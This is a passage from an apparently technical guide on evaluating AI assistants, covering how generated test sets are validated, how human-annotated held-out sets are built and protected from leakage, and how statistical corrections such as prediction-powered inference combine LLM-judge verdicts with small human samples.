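| Wrong tool calls or outputs in some items | The share of valid items fell at about the same rate | Any metric that considers only the instructions |
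| A model rewrote instructions with 90% of the words hidden | The share of outputs close to a real one fell from 100% to 24% | Ranking agreement stayed at 1; the Vendi score rose from 9.8 to 25.0 |
| One conversation repeated throughout | The Vendi score fell to 1; outputs covered only 0.4% of the real ones | Ranking agreement stayed at 1; 99% of outputs were close to a real one |

A test that repeats one conversation 225 times can therefore rank assistants perfectly. There were only three assistants, so even a random order would be right one time in six. On another benchmark, the same repetition lowered the ranking agreement. Still, a developer who reports only rank correlation could easily miss that a test is nearly worthless.

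SynAE also detected a subtler fault. To add variety, the researchers changed "art" to "sporting" in some requests, but the assistant still asked in its next message whether the user preferred museums or concerts. Diversity improved, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82.

Generated tests for tool use can also be too hard. Three assistants succeeded in 100%, 64% and 96% of the original T1 tasks, but in 100%, 32% and 30% of the tasks in one generated version. The last two assistants also swapped ranks.

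SynAE's main limitation is that it compares generated tests with a real dataset, so a test that shares the dataset's omissions will look faithful. It also checks only fixed records, so it does not cover tests in which a simulated user reacts to the assistant.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tests written by a single model. *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation* (Driouich, Cao and Thomas, 2025) uses three agents to select varied passages, disguise personal details and write questions. A judge model rated their questions more diverse than those from two other methods, but the paper does not compare them with human-written questions or check how systems rank on them. The agents also work in sequence rather than simulating people who react to one another.

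Some evidence comes from *SimEval-IR* (2026), which used simulated searchers to rank ten search systems. Searchers whose clicks were more like real people's tended to rank the systems more accurately.

### Decisions a generated test can support

Generated tests are well suited to finding bugs, because a single genuine failure reveals one even if the simulated customer talks oddly. Gill and colleagues recommend using them this way, as cheap, large-scale "unit tests". A person should still read the failures, since some will be caused by errors in the tests. Passing also provides little evidence about how the system handles kinds of requests that the generator didn't produce.

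Synthetic test problems can be about as hard as natural ones. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on documents that contradict each other. The models recognised 36.0% of the natural contradictions and 32.2% of the synthetic ones. This difference could be due to chance, although only 27 of the contradictions were natural.

Developers can also use generated tests to compare settings of one system, such as how many passages to retrieve, if the benefit doesn't depend on how people phrase their questions. This is easy to misjudge, as the keyword search in Warsaw showed, so Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before choosing. Developers can use a grounded multiple-choice test of factual knowledge to separate weak models from strong ones and make a shortlist.

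A generated test set should not be used to choose between the last two models on that shortlist, especially if they write in different styles. It also cannot predict how often an assistant will succeed with real customers, since even a perfect rank correlation would not have revealed the drop in Warsaw.

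## Keeping the test set human-annotated

A developer needs held-out items from people for decisions that a generated test cannot support, and has to set those items aside before generating any data.

### From customer records to a test set

Suppose the shop has records of 900 customers who asked about returns. The developer first draws 300 of these customers at random for the test set, because a developer who has already read the synthetic conversations may be tempted to pick human ones that resemble them. The draw should be by customer, not by message, so that two messages about the same jacket aren't split between the test set and the remaining records. The developer can remove names and addresses, but should leave typing errors in and not fill in missing order numbers.

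The developer can use the other 600 records to give the generator examples, train a user simulator or refine the judge model's instructions. The 300 test records must stay out of all three uses. They can also leak indirectly if the developer reads the test failures, notices that many involve gifts and generates 500 synthetic gift returns for training. The assistant may well improve, but the test score will overstate its progress on problems the developer didn't see. The developer can instead use failures on some of the other 600 records to guide training.

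After generation, the developer replaces names and numbers with placeholders and compares every synthetic conversation with the test set. Shared word sequences reveal copying, and embeddings reveal paraphrases. Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because many customers do write "the jacket is too small". The developer should therefore measure how closely the 600 other human records resemble the test items, and check any synthetic conversation that comes closer than those records do. If one is a copy, the developer should delete it and keep the test item, because deleting common requests from the test set would leave only unusual ones.

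*How2Everything* (2026) trained a small judge model on 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5, after removing any overlap with its human-labelled examples. On those examples, the judge matched GPT-5's verdict 90.5% of the time but the human majority's only 80.5% of the time, so testing it only against GPT-5's labels would have made it look ten points better.

The developer also records where each part of a test item came from:

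| Part of the item | Source |
|---|---|
| The customer's messages | A real customer |
| The correct outcome | A program, from the purchase date and the refund rule; an employee checks it |
| Whether the assistant explained the outcome clearly | Two employees, and a third if they disagree |

Recording who labelled each test case prevents misunderstandings about what a score means. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality test cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model, which the researchers call a real weakness.

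The two employees should judge independently and without seeing a judge model's verdict. Any judge model should then be compared with how often the two agree. *CultureConverse* (2026), which simulates conversations about East and Southeast Asian cultures, makes this kind of comparison. GPT-5 mini's ratings were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, and in most regions they were about as close to people's ratings as those were to one another. But the researchers chose GPT-5 mini from 11 judges using the same human ratings, which tends to make the chosen judge look slightly better than it is. Choosing the judge on one half of the ratings and measuring it on the other would avoid this.

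Test sets also become less useful over time, because the shop changes its rules and developers gradually tune their assistants to a test they run every week. Replacing a quarter of the items every few months helps, if the developer runs the same assistants once on both the old and new items to make the scores comparable. This is harder if people have to judge every answer. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts evaluated models on executives' decisions, warns that another group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes infeasible as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A stored outcome such as "refund the belt but not the jacket" stays useful for longer, because a program can check any future assistant against it.

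Recorded requests are not enough to test an interactive task, because the customer's later messages were replies to a different assistant. The developer adds, say, 100 live sessions with real customers, or with recruited people if that is impossible, and randomly assigns them to the competing assistants. If an assistant succeeds in 76% of 100 sessions of its own, the standard error is about 4.3 points. This is too imprecise to distinguish two similar assistants, but precise enough to show that a simulated customer is unrealistically easy if the same assistant succeeds with it 90% of the time.

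### Threats to human labels

Annotators may paste the task into a chatbot, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected happened in their pilot. A rule against this, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, is hard to enforce when annotators work remotely. Employees who work on site are easier to supervise. The developer can also include items whose answers are only in the shop's own system, and check whether an annotator's mistakes match those of a popular model.

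Scores on public test sets can mislead because of contamination, noisy labels and over-optimisation, according to *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also counts earlier exposure to semantically related material as contamination, and a search for identical text would miss it. A private set drawn from the shop's own records is much safer, unless someone sends it to an outside service that keeps the prompts for training.

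Human annotators also make mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of outcomes, an assistant that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 77%, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect one scores 95%. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between scores shrink. A majority vote of three annotators would cut the error rate from 5% to 0.7% if their errors were independent, but it would not help if all three had learned the same wrong rule from the guidelines.

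Two employees can reasonably disagree about a label, such as whether a refusal was polite. Deleting disputed items makes the labels look cleaner, but it also removes the cases where assistants differ most in judgment. Reporting separate scores for agreed and disputed items keeps this information.

When a task is beyond most annotators, majority votes may confirm a common mistake. The developer can hire experts, as *EuroExec* did, or split the task into parts that people can check. For example, an employee who cannot judge a long answer on import duties may still be able to look up the rate and have a program do the calculation.

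### How many items a comparison needs

If an assistant succeeds on 76% of 300 items, the standard error is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 300) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. The true rate plausibly lies between 71% and 81%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Subgroups are much less certain: if 30 of the 300 items concern gifts, the standard error for gifts is nearly eight points.

Testing both assistants on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because items that both pass or both fail cancel out. The last column below shows the true gap that a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time.

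| Design | Standard error of the difference | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different items for each assistant | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| The same 300 items, with different outcomes on 15% | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| The same 1,200 items, with different outcomes on 15% | 1.1 points | 3 points |

Much smaller samples are common. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) chose a judge by testing GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 on 20 to 40 labelled preference pairs from each of four datasets. On a mathematics set, GPT-5.5 matched only 10 of 20 labels, against 14 for GLM-5.1, and the researchers disqualified it. On another set of 20, GPT-5.5 matched 16 labels and GLM-5.1 matched 12. The two tied on the other two datasets, and each matched 82 of the 120 labels overall.

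### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

People can label 300 conversations much more easily than 10,000, whereas a judge model can label 10,000 but has systematic biases. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimate = judge's mean on many items + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled items.

Suppose the judge reports 82% success on 10,000 conversations. On another 300, which people have also labelled, the judge reports 84% and people report 76%. The judge is eight points too generous there, so the estimate is 82 − 8 = 74%. If people and judge disagree on 18% of the 300, the labels divide as follows:

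| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| People: success | 213 | 15 |
| People: failure | 39 | 33 |

The method removes the bias, but here it saves almost no human labels. Its precision depends on the variance of the difference between judge and human labels, which is 0.18 − 0.08² = 0.174. This is only slightly less than the variance of the human labels alone, 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. After adding the small uncertainty from the 10,000 judged items, the standard error is 2.44 points, compared with 2.47 for the 300 human labels alone, which is the same improvement that about seven more human labels would give.

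A weighted version counts the judge only in part:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on many items − judge's mean on the labelled items).

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. For n labelled and N judged items, the best weight is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge)).

The human label and the judge's label are both "success" in 71% of the labelled conversations, so the covariance is 0.71 − 0.76 × 0.84 = 0.0716. The judge's variance is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344, which gives λ = 0.52. The estimate becomes 76 + 0.52 × (82 − 84) = 75.0%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Without a judge, the shop would need about 376 human labels for the same precision, 25% more than it has.

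With an unlimited number of judged items, n human labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) human labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. Here ρ² is 0.21, so the judge can add at most the equivalent of 26% more labels, or let the shop reach the same precision with at most 21% fewer.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, adjusts the judge's measured success rate for its error rates. This judge correctly labels 93% of successes but 46% of failures, which gives an estimated success rate of 71% with a standard error of about five points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this method is less precise than even plain prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect.

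### What the correction assumes

The labelled conversations must be randomly sampled from the same kind of conversations that the judge scores. If people label April's returns and the judge scores December's, when many more customers return gifts, the eight-point correction may no longer apply. The developer also must not have tuned the judge on the labelled conversations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that evaluation tools rarely separate the data for aligning a judge from the data for validating it.

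The method also treats the human labels as correct. Suppose annotators had secretly copied the judge's verdict on a third of the items. The success rate in the human labels would then appear to be about 78.7%, the correction would shrink to 5.3 points, and the plain estimate would rise from 74% to 76.7%. The result would also look more precise, because disagreement between the human labels and the judge would fall from 18% to 12%.

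Each model being evaluated needs its own labelled sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's error rates measured on one model can be reused for another. Fiedler measured judge quality with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers the judge recognises plus the share of wrong answers it recognises, minus 1. A judge with a J of 0 does no better than guessing. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 when judging Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, judging the same two models, had a J of 0.09 and 0.38, so the gap can't be mainly due to Gemma 4 judging a related model. On these biology questions, sharing the error rates produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was better.

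### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that for yes-or-no verdicts on random samples, no unbiased method beats the optimally weighted one. They also show that if the tested model succeeds at least as often as the judge agrees with the true verdicts, and the judge agrees at least half the time, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Under those conditions, n labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 2n labels alone.

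Suppose an assistant succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, and a judge marks 90 of the 100 correctly. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all ten failures but also ten successes. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that passed all 100 tasks would also agree with people 90% of the time, but its verdicts would give the developer no information.

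A high agreement rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate savings or low bias. At 82% agreement, a judge may score one assistant up to 18 points too high and another up to 18 points too low. Its uncorrected verdicts are guaranteed to rank the two correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 36 points.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and MT-bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below two when the tested model was about as good as the judge or better.

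The limit does not apply if judging is much easier than the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model can raise the value of the human labels up to fourfold. The limit also does not apply to the shop's judge, which agrees with people 82% of the time while the assistant succeeds only 76% of the time, but this judge still adds just 25% to the labels' value. The same limit applies to cheap human labels. If crowdworkers agree with experts less often than the assistant succeeds, adding their labels can at best double the value of the expert labels.

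### Savings on real data

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using about 410 to 490 votes for each pair, but let the methods use only a tenth of the votes. GPT-5.2 recognised 82% of Claude's wins over Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% of its losses. Against Qwen3-235B, the figures were 64% and 50%, close to chance. Combined with the true win rates, these figures imply that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on about 73% of the votes in the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56 to 57% in the other two. These estimates are rough because they come from only 41 to 49 votes per pair.

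The 90% confidence intervals from GPT-5.2's uncorrected verdicts missed the true win rate against Qwen3 in all 1,000 random splits of the data. The weighted method's intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the plain method and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But by the standard formula, an interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed in this test.

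Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, had more success with product search. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries to 30 human annotations cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Achieving this with human annotations alone would take about 62% more of them, or 19 extra labels. The LLM judgments cost $946, or around $50 per label saved, which is more than many annotators would charge. However, judging only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same precision, which would reduce the cost to about $2.50 per label. Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgments to rank three versions of a live system, and a later test with real customers confirmed the order. The best version raised daily sales by about 4%.

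The table expresses such results as the number of extra human labels each judge was worth. The Chatbot Arena figures are the formula's predictions from GPT-5.2's error rates.

| Test | Human labels | Worth in extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Invented shop example | 300 | 25% |
| Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged by GPT-5.2 (Chen and colleagues) | 41 | about 24% |
| Claude against Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by GPT-5.2 (Chen and colleagues) | 49 | about 2% |
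| Product search, judged by Claude 3 Sonnet (Divekar) | 30 | 62% |
| Product search, judged by Claude 3 Haiku (Divekar) | 30 | 33% |

Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor if it is below 0.2, with at least 15 human labels. By this rule, the shop's judge is barely usable. Arawjo also found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk is highest when agreement with people is "almost perfect". A judge with little random error but a small, steady bias could have this effect, because the bias alone can then produce a statistically significant result.

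A judge used to compare two systems has to predict the difference between their human scores on the same item. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences. On six machine-translation datasets, testing both systems on the same texts was generally more efficient than testing them on separate texts.

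Xu and Sun (2026) note in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that gains from the weighted method are often small or negligible in practice. One reason is that a judge may be reliable on some kinds of items and misleading on others. Their method uses the judge's verdicts only where they are informative. In the shop, this could mean using the judge for simple refunds and only people for gifts.

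Sometimes the shop only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit, say 30%. Feng and colleagues translate this limit into the failure rate that the judge would report, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the judge's errors. With the error rates above, the assistant passes only if the judge reports less than about 15% failures. The judge reports 18%, so the assistant does not pass. The failure rate in the 300 human labels alone is 24%, which is low enough to pass the ordinary test. This judge is not good enough to make Feng and colleagues' method more powerful than using human labels alone, though a better judge could.

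Developers who choose the next comparison based on earlier votes need a further correction. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) give more weight to comparisons that the system rarely selects. When they ranked ten models, this weighting kept the confidence intervals reliable, while the standard weighted method failed under most selection rules. The judge also made the intervals for the models' scores 19% narrower, though a reward model simulated the "human" votes.

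They also prove that, however good the judge is, the share of human votes on a pair of models cannot shrink towards zero without a loss of precision as long as people's preferences vary. In a fully artificial test, a perfect judge cut the cost of running the models by 53%, a middling one by 14% and a useless one by 0.2%.
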